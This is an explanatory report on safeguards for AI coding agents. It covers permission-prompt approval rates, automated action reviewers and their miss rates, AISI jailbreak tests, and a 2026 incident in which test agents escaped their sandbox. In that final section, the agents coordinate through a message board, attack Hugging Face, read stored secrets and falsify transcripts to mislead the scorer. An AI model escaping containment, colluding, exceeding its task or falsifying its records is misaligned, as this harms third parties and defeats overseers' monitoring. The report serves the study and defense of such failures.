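Strict limits are easier to justify when an organisation can predict which work they will disrupt. Davidovich and colleagues ran each task's standard solution in the sandbox before testing any agents. On the 50 tasks where the solution still worked, the agents' average success barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 tasks that needed a different solution, average success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A company could run its own routine jobs through a sandbox in the same way, then allow access only to the network addresses and folders those jobs need.

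## Do human approval and automated review catch dangerous actions?

Even a well-configured sandbox leaves some requests to be judged case by case, such as a download from an address outside the allowlist. The harness can pause and show the user a permission prompt, or it can pass the request to an automated reviewer. People are bad at spotting a rare dangerous command among many routine prompts. Automated reviewers do much better when the command is plainly dangerous, but in independent tests where the user's instructions were vague, they approved most of the actions that exceeded what the user had authorized.

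### How people answer permission prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to figures that Anthropic published in August 2026. The company had reported 93% in March. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that turns off these prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. Almost half of active command-line users have also written rules that approve some commands in advance. Many of those rules allow any Python program, which can do nearly anything a shell command can.

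Most approval prompts concern harmless actions that a careful person would approve, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer also approves about 99% of the requests it receives. To learn whether people read the prompts, researchers have had to ask or test them.

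Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). About 48% of survey respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that after a series of similar requests, "I stopped caring". However, 77% of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

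Carefully reviewing an agent's code doesn't seem to make developers much more careful about approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, from reading secrets to running destructive commands. They found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who didn't (43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Both surveys rely on volunteers describing their own habits, so the agreement between them matters more than the exact percentages.

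*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of file damage and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, typically because it showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) explores a remedy in which the reviewer considers a command's consequences and the harness rolls the command back if the reviewer refuses it.

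People who skip approval prompts may still supervise in other ways. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% said they interrupt or redirect an agent while it works, and 52% said they check the result afterwards. This can catch a bad design or a mistaken approach, but it can't prevent a deletion like the one PocketOS suffered, which took nine seconds.

### One dangerous command among many

In the largest direct test of human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one ordinary prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing harmful ran when testers approved the command. Anthropic also tested Claude Code's auto mode on the same commands.

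| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode stopped 89.0%. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

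Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed about the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but some of the drop could also occur because people who click without reading get through more prompts and so make up more of the testers who reach that point.

The testers had less reason to be careful than ordinary users, because they weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. This probably lowered the share of dangerous commands they stopped, though knowing they were in a study may have raised it. Anthropic published the result a week before it began making auto mode the default for most plans, so it had an interest in the comparison. It didn't report how many harmless commands either side blocked in the study. Because the planted commands were clearly dangerous,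 the 89% is weak evidence about requests where the danger depends on what the user meant.

People can do much better under easier conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. The descriptions were in plain language, the session was short, and a high proportion of the actions were worth refusing. People using coding agents usually have none of these advantages, so their position is closer to that of Anthropic's testers.

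In a second group, a model let some actions run and sent the others to the participant for approval. The model sent all seven of the excessive actions to participants, who approved 46% of them.

A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later, and they blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the comparison isn't fully randomised, but it doesn't support the idea that letting users set their own rules fixes the problem.

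### How the automated reviewers decide

Auto mode doesn't review everything. According to Anthropic's product documentation, *Permission modes*, when auto mode starts, the harness sets aside user rules so broad that they would let any code run unreviewed. For each action, it first applies the user's remaining rules. It then lets the agent read files and edit those in its working folder, apart from some protected ones, without review. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests, goes to the reviewer, which is Claude Sonnet 5 by default.

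The reviewer is instructed to assess what an action would actually do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer has to judge the script's contents. It also has to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user approves it, which covers cases like the branch deletion described earlier.

The harness gives this reviewer the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue the reviewer into a bad decision, and it removes tool results because they can contain planted instructions. Anthropic accepts that this leaves the reviewer unable to check some details. For example, if the agent asks to cancel job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

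Codex can act inside its sandbox without review. OpenAI's Auto-review checks its requests to reach a blocked network address or change files outside the sandbox, along with some calls to outside tools. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

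This reviewer has more information. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and can run its own read-only checks. It can therefore find out who owns a job, but it is also exposed to text that the agent or an attacker wrote.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most actions other than reading files and editing the working folder | Requests to leave the sandbox, and some calls to outside tools |
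| What it receives | User messages, project instructions, most tool calls | User messages, the agent's visible messages, tool calls and their results |
| After a refusal | The agent gets the reason and can try another way | The agent gets the reason and must find a safer way or ask the user |
| After repeated refusals | After 3 in a row or 20 in a session, the user gets prompts again | After 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews, the harness ends the agent's turn |

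Users can overrule both reviewers in some cases. In Codex, a user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer may still refuse it. In Claude Code, the user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, telling the agent "you can force-push" (overwrite a project's shared history) isn't enough unless the user also names the branch.

Auto mode's reviewer also enforces limits that users mention in conversation, such as "don't push". It rereads the conversation each time to find these limits, so a limit is lost if the harness removes the message that states it when shortening a long conversation. Anthropic therefore advises users who need a guarantee to write a rule that blocks the action.

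These reviewers are good at catching mistakes like one Claude made inside Anthropic. After failing to upload a report to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt, and the user decided what to do next.

### What the developers measured

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions when it launched the feature in March 2026. Trębacz and colleagues published comparable tests of Auto-review in April 2026.

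| Reviewer | Test set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 0.4% of harmless actions blocked |
| Auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | 17% missed |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% missed |
| Auto-review | Real requests that OpenAI staff had approved | 0.9% refused |
| Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% missed (90.3% caught) |
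| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections aimed at theft or running hostile code | 0.7% missed |

These figures don't show which product is better, because each company tested its product on cases it wrote or collected itself. Auto mode's hardest test used actions that agents had attempted in real use, while OpenAI used synthetic ones because its internal traffic contained too few dangerous cases. Synthetic cases may be easier to recognize as dangerous. Auto mode missed 17% of the real overeager actions but only 5.7% of the synthetic attempts to send data out, though the two sets also contain different kinds of action.

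In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. For example, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

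The 17% comes from nine misses in 52 cases, which is too few to fix the true rate closely. For an observed share *p* in *n* cases, a standard 95% range (the Wilson interval) is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

With *p* = 9/52 and *n* = 52, this gives about 9% to 30% as the plausible range for the share of overeager actions that auto mode missed at launch. That range assumes the 52 cases are a fair sample. But they came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

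Deliberate attacks have since exposed weaknesses in both companies' reviewers. OpenAI's red-teamers, people and programs that deliberately look for failures, misled Auto-review into approving commands it should have refused. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, did the same to Anthropic's auto mode with synthetic attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never had access to some of those attacks, which suggests the reviewer hadn't merely learned the examples.

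Trębacz and colleagues also warn against relying on Auto-review to stop a model that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where no review takes place. OpenAI (2026) reports that, in addition to using the reviewer for its own staff, it restricts which sites Codex can reach and logs the agent's actions and approvals.

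### When dangerous actions are rare

Suppose an automated reviewer judges 100,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous. This proportion is invented because nobody has published a real one. At auto mode's error rates at launch, the reviewer would miss 17% of the dangerous actions, or about three, and catch about 17. It would also block 0.4% of the 99,980 harmless actions, or about 400, so only around 4% of the actions it blocked would be dangerous.

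At the rates given earlier for auto mode's fast first stage alone and for both stages together, the same 100,000 actions would turn out like this:

| | Dangerous actions caught, out of 20 | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | about 19 | about 8,500 |
| Both stages | about 17 | about 400 |

The second stage lets through about two more dangerous actions but avoids about 8,100 false alarms. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much disruption a false alarm causes. In auto mode, it usually causes one retry, because the agent is told why the action was blocked and looks for another approach.

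A false alarm does more harm if it goes to a person. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to a human reviewer can make a system less safe, because every routine request uses up attention the reviewer will need for the dangerous one. The arithmetic above supports this. If the harness sent all 417 flagged actions to a user who refused dangerous ones as often as Anthropic's testers did, the user would stop about two of the 17 dangerous actions. At the rate in Yan's second group, the user would stop about nine, while blocking by default stops all 17.

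When dangerous actions are more common, a larger share of the reviewer's refusals are correct. If 200 of the 100,000 actions were dangerous, the reviewer would catch about 166 and still block about 400 harmless ones, so nearly 30% of its refusals would be right. A team could reasonably choose a stricter reviewer for an agent working on live systems than for one editing a personal website.

### When the user's request is vague

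These calculations all assume that the launch rates hold, but they held up poorly in the first independent test. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called AmPermBench from 128 maintenance requests, such as cancelling jobs or clearing out old files. Each request made the user's aim clear but left open how far the agent could go. Among the 253 actions examined that changed something, auto mode let through 81.0% of the dangerous ones (95% range 73.8% to 87.4%).

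One reason is that auto mode never reviewed 93 of the 253 actions, because they were edits to files inside the project, which it allows automatically. When the usual command for a task wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing the files that recorded the system's state. In the clean-up tasks, where this happened most, auto mode missed 92.9% of dangerous actions.

Anthropic exempts project edits because developers can inspect and undo them with version control, which keeps earlier copies of each file. That reasoning works less well when changing a file affects something outside the project than when it only changes source code. The exemption still applied in November 2026, except to the protected files.

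The reviewer also performed poorly on the 160 actions it did judge. It blocked 29.7% of the dangerous ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so on these tasks a refusal gave almost no information about whether an action was dangerous.

Ji and colleagues don't think their 81% miss rate contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because the two figures come from different kinds of tasks. They deliberately chose ambiguous requests, so their figure doesn't estimate how often auto mode misses dangerous actions in ordinary use. It does show how much a reviewer's performance depends on what the user has said.

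Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested that dependence in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. In one of their tasks, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose files it may delete. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves. The researchers ran the 128 AmPermBench tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and on Qwen Code. The reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code.

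The researchers then sent the same recorded actions back to the reviewers with one sentence added to each request. The sentence might allow the agent to delete only files in the development area that belonged to Alex and to the login component. For comparison, the researchers also repeated the original requests.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original → scope stated | Authorised actions blocked, original → scope stated |
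|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Both kinds of error fell together, which a stricter or looser reviewer can't achieve. (Claude Code's starting figure differs from the 54% above because its reviewer doesn't always give the same answer. Three passes over the same 24 actions produced 13, 10 and 16 misses.)

The original misses may not have been the reviewers' fault. Of 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor any tool result, so no reviewer could have known it. The user might have known it, so if people read the approval questions they are sent, asking them has an advantage over automated review.

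Using a stronger model as the reviewer didn't solve the problem either. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84 out-of-scope actions, and Qwen Code's rose from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model declined to answer at the second stage, which the harness treats as a refusal. On a separate set of 224 harmless actions, Claude Code's false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

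Showing reviewers the tool results helped only when the user had stated the scope. Across ten model set-ups, it cut the miss rate from 9% to 2% when the scope was stated, but the rate went from 58% to 62% when requests were vague. The effect was largest when an agent cancelled a job by its number, because only an earlier tool result showed who owned the job. Auto mode withholds tool results by design, so it can miss such actions, which matters most for users who give careful instructions.

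Some errors remained even with full information. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. Its stated reason was usually that the damage would be small or reversible. A user who had told the agent "only my files" would probably not accept that reason.

The clearest benefit came from stating the scope, before any review took place. When the agents ran the tasks again with the scope stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended correctly rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. However, Yang and colleagues wrote the sentences stating the scope from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always complete and correct. Real users will forget restrictions or get them wrong, and nobody has measured how much of the benefit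 would remain when they do. The study also included no attackers trying to get out-of-scope actions past the reviewers.

### Harm in real sessions

Test results don't show which form of approval leads to less harm in ordinary work. Anthropic has published one comparison, based on Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting records from a live database.

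Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so differences in how often each mode is flagged could distort it. Suppose Anthropic's systems flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, perhaps because agents in auto mode work longer, giving the systems more to flag. Serious unrequested harm would then occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions (1% × 6.3%) and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions (3% × 2.4%). Auto mode would be slightly worse overall, even though harm is much less common in its flagged sessions. Anthropic hasn't published the share of sessions flagged in each mode, so it's unknown which mode has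 the higher rate of harm across all sessions.

Users also choose a mode to suit the task. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand. If they do, manual sessions will include more of the work in which a mistake can reach a severity of 7, regardless of which mode prevents mistakes better. Randomly assigning similar tasks to the two modes and counting harm across all sessions would remove both problems.

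## How well do safeguards stop people from using agents to do harm?

Permission prompts and automated reviewers offer little protection against a user who wants to do harm. To stop such users, AI companies train models to refuse harmful requests, scan requests and outputs with classifiers, ban accounts, and reserve the riskiest abilities for vetted users. By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had bypassed the safeguards of every system it had tested, though the best-defended systems took its experts hours rather than minutes. Models that anyone can download are much less protected, because users can remove the safeguards.

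### Refusals and classifiers

Developers first train the model to decline harmful requests. One method, OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, teaches the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Jailbreaks are designed to defeat this training, so companies have added safeguards that don't depend on the model's judgement. In 2025, for example, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screened requests and replies in real time.

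A screening model is often weaker than the model it protects. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that an attacker may be able to communicate with the main model in a form the screening model doesn't understand. A company that improves the main model without improving the screening can therefore make the system easier to attack.

Newer systems also look for signs of misuse inside the main model. According to the security company NeuralTrust, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 has an activation classifier that checks the model's internal activity as it writes for patterns that suggest harmful content is coming. If the classifier detects one, the system pauses the output while a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue.

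OpenAI runs every conversation through a fast classifier that only checks whether the topic is biology or hacking. If it is, a slower model that needs more computing power judges whether the response breaks OpenAI's rules. The company also used more than 700,000 processor-hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for jailbreaks that work on many kinds of request.

Refusal training has improved too. On OpenAI's set of hacking-related jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. Classifiers might have caught some of the requests the models didn't refuse, but a real attacker can also keep trying after a refusal. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also tested Astra with jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and had its latest attacker models search for new ones.

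### Why misuse is harder to spot with agents

A person can divide a harmful project into steps that each look ordinary. Someone trying to break into a hospital's network might have one agent list the hospital's public servers, another identify the software on them, and a third check that software for known flaws. A classifier that evaluates each request separately would label all three requests routine. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign divided their attacks this way.

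Companies can respond by examining a user's activity as a whole. OpenAI has made its safeguards better at using context from several conversations, and reports that Astra resists jailbreaks better over long tasks. But a company can only link conversations on its own service. An attacker could spread the work over several accounts, or give the most suspicious steps to another company's model.

Even a complete record may not show whether the work is legitimate. A security consultant working for the hospital would ask for the same three things as the attacker, and a classifier can't verify from the conversation that the consultant has the hospital's permission. The 2025 attackers exploited this by claiming to be security testers.

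This difficulty helps explain why companies have guarded against biological misuse more successfully than against hacking. AISI observes that a category of request is easier to block when few people have a harmless reason to make it. People who protect software routinely look for flaws in it, so a strict filter on hacking also obstructs defenders, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the intrusion into its systems.

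### Judging the user instead of the request

If a request doesn't reveal its purpose, a company can look at who is making it. OpenAI trained Astra to be more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, refusing them a broader range of dual-use requests, which could serve legitimate or harmful ends. This is less drastic than a ban, so the company can act on weaker evidence.

Companies can also loosen their safeguards for people whose work they have checked. OpenAI offered three levels of access to GPT-5.5:

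| Access | Safeguards | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Standard | General, professional and programming work |
| Trusted Access for Cyber | More precise limits for verified defenders | Most defensive work, such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking fixes |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Fewest refusals, with stronger identity checks and account controls | Specialised work, such as authorised attacks on a client's systems |

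By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept their most capable hacking configurations behind separate access levels, according to the analyst firm Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. Vetting users gives a company evidence it can't get from the conversation. But an organisation that has never applied may not get approval quickly enough in an emergency, and vetted accounts are more valuable to thieves than ordinary ones.

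Resold access, which some attackers used in autumn 2026, weakens controls on accounts because the person using the account isn't the one the company knows about. If the company bans the account, the reseller loses it, but the customer can move to another. If several customers share an account, its history is also a poor guide to what any one of them is doing. Refusals and classifiers still apply to resold access.

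### How long the safeguards withstand experts

AISI's testers pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests to the same model. By the December 2025 report, they had found one for every system they tested. The jailbroken models answered harmful requests almost as accurately as similarly capable models with no safeguards.

The best evidence of progress comes from two tests of safeguards against biological misuse, on leading systems released six months apart. An expert got past the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Getting past the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours and required the expert to develop a new jailbreak.

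Safeguards were much weaker against other kinds of misuse than against biological misuse. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that jailbreaks in AISI's tests took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Some systems also answered certain harmful requests without a jailbreak.

A more recent result suggests that safeguards against hacking have improved. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report from May, reports that the lab's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest ChatGPT model.

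| System tested | Type of misuse | Expert time to get past the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Leading system, 2024–25 | Biology | 10 minutes |
| Leading system released six months later | Biology | More than 7 hours |
| Late-2025 comparison | Biology | 5 hours |
| Late-2025 comparison | Other harmful content | 10 minutes |
| Newest ChatGPT model, May 2026 | Hacking | About 6 hours |

The tests covered different models and requests, so the table doesn't establish a trend for hacking. But it shows that a commercial system can resist misuse for hours in this area, where defenders and attackers make similar requests.

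These times could underestimate how long an outsider would need. For one round of tests on its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI access to unreleased prototypes, to versions of its models with some protections removed, and to the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. It also switched off some safeguards and account enforcement so that the testers could examine individual parts. An ordinary attacker would have none of this help and might lose several accounts. AISI also expects a novice to take far longer than its experts.

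However, automation could reduce the skilled work that jailbreaking requires. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The team has also used a program that sent thousands of prompts to an unnamed model until the model gave instructions for making a lethal mixture. That many requests might attract attention on a real account, so monitoring becomes more important as these tools spread.

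The value of a jailbreak also depends on how long it keeps working. If an attacker spends seven hours finding one and uses it for 1,000 requests, that is about 25 seconds of work per request. If the company detects and fixes it after ten requests, that rises to 42 minutes per request. Fast detection can therefore protect a service even when its safeguards can't keep every expert out. AISI reports its findings to the companies so they can fix the weaknesses before others exploit them.

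More capable models don't automatically have better safeguards. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a difficult science test, with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition on agent security. GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work a company puts into them.

### What the safeguards are holding back

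Tests with the safeguards switched off show what an attacker could gain from a successful jailbreak. In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the models had to break into a simulated company network that its designers had already reviewed for security. Builders of such tests often plant a way in, but nobody had done so here. Both models succeeded on what AISI calls its hardest test of this kind. The result measures the models' ability without safeguards, which public users would also have to get past.

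The nonprofit SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol with its biological content filters off. According to OpenAI's system card, the model answered 53.5% of questions correctly on a practical virology test on which human experts had averaged 22.1%. SecureBio concluded that the model could substantially help some people, including experienced laboratory scientists with little computing background, but still had important weaknesses in judgement.

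AI models can help novices too. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus. Those with access to leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan as those with only the internet (95% range 2.8 to 7.9). If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would have. Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out, so this doesn't measure how many people could produce a virus. But it suggests that filters on biological requests are blocking help that would be useful to an attacker.

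### Models that users can download

A company that hosts a model can run classifiers beside it, ban users and fix weaknesses as they appear. With an open-weight model, the user controls the whole system. AISI reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, and the user can leave out any classifier. The developer also can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

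Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones, but the gap depends on which closed model is used for comparison. AISI found that experts could break open models about as quickly as the less well-defended closed ones, so keeping a model's weights private helps only if the company also builds good safeguards around it.

An alternative is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing it from the training data. Researchers have found early evidence that this can prevent harmful abilities while preserving useful ones. It would be harder to undo than a refusal, but AISI says it is still unclear how precise or effective the method is in practice. It also seems better suited to specialised biology than to hacking, because knowledge of software flaws also helps people fix them.

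### Anthropic's pause on new releases

In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its misuse classifiers were, in chief executive Dario Amodei's words, "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had paused the general release of new frontier (most advanced) models until it could improve the classifiers.

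The decision is strong evidence that safeguards had fallen behind what Anthropic's models could do, because the company was giving up revenue by waiting. But Anthropic also stood to gain from appearing cautious. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that responsible practices help Anthropic recruit staff and sometimes attract customers, which puts pressure on competitors to follow. The statement about the classifiers gives no test results, so outsiders can't tell from it how far the classifiers fell short or what would justify ending the pause.

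### Deterring attackers or diverting them

These safeguards can be useful even if they don't stop every attacker. AISI argues that strong protection on the most capable models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous ability but most attackers can't yet use it. During that time, companies can give vetted defenders access, and governments can prepare for when weaker safeguards or cheaper models make the ability widely available.

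AISI's comparison of open and closed models roughly indicates how long this period lasts. On hacking tasks, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If a gap of four to seven months also applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, open models would match its hacking ability between January and April 2027.

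Sceptics can point out that many attackers don't need the best model, since familiar weaknesses were enough for the attacks of autumn 2026. If Astra refuses to help attack a company that hasn't installed a two-year-old security fix, the attacker may lose only a few minutes switching to another model. Bans and refusals would then reduce misuse of one company's product but have little effect on the number of attacks.

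The trade in resold access complicates that argument. If open models were just as useful, attackers would have little reason to pay for commercial ones, unless they found them cheaper or more convenient. Their continued demand suggests that commercial models still offer them something extra, and that restricting access can hinder them. To measure how much, researchers would need to know whether attackers give up, buy another account or carry on with a weaker model after a company blocks them.

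Both accounts are probably right about different attackers. Safeguards on leading models are unlikely to stop many routine break-ins that an older model can carry out. They matter more when an attack depends on abilities that only the newest models have, such as finding unknown flaws in well-protected systems. A delay of four to seven months gives software makers time to fix many such flaws, provided they have access to the same models. The same delay helps much less in biology, where preparing for a new threat can mean developing and manufacturing a vaccine.

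## What did the 2026 containment failures show about safeguards?

Companies also need safeguards to contain their agents during development and testing. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had switched off some of the protections that customers get, so the incidents are limited evidence about commercial products. But several other safeguards that were supposed to be working failed. At OpenAI, staff saw warnings weeks before the worst damage and let the tests continue.

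### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It had trained the research model to be highly persistent and never meant to release it. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access. They installed software through a shared internal package server, and all used the same login.

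That server became the way out. Agents used it to leave notes for one another, and then exploited weaknesses in it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 workers in Hugging Face's live dataset service, collected passwords and access keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. The chronology in OpenAI's technical report shows how many chances there were to intervene:

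| Date (2026) | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Agents kept their access |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | The package server failed, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the server, withdrew the shared login and blocked the known weaknesses; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
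| 8 July | Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server | None recorded |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged an attack on OpenAI's own systems | Responders began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and blocked the test |

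The decision on 27 June is the hardest to excuse because responders already knew that agents were exchanging messages through the server and using it to move around the network. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It also says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the importance of the message board.

The July repair lasted less than two days. It fixed the weaknesses that responders had found but left agents connected to the same kind of server. The rebuilt server came online early on 6 July. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, but an agent got through just after midnight on 8 July. OpenAI eventually removed the server from this research environment.

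Rebuilding the server also did not change what the research model had already learned. OpenAI had trained the model while the message board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI later found in a review that agents probed systems that were off limits more often as one training run went on, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. A containment failure during training can therefore affect a model's behaviour after engineers have fixed the original fault.

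OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face intrusion while investigating an attack on its own systems. The alert for that attack came on 19 July and concerned agents running a different unreleased model. Responders found Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

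Even a same-day response was slow compared with the agents. On 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors, and took control of a machine that hosted the package server.

### What independent investigators found

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

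OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from one another. Once they could communicate, they divided up the work and did things that none could have done alone. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the others. Agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined anyway, so their training had not stopped them either.

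The agents also researched how to falsify records of their own actions, because they wrongly believed that the test's automated scorer would read them. Wijk and colleagues found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The technique that worked made the transcript show a different command from the one the agent had run. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. Both statements could be true if they refer to different records. Either way, a company needs a log that the agent can't alter, because a monitor can't reliably detect misconduct from falsified records.

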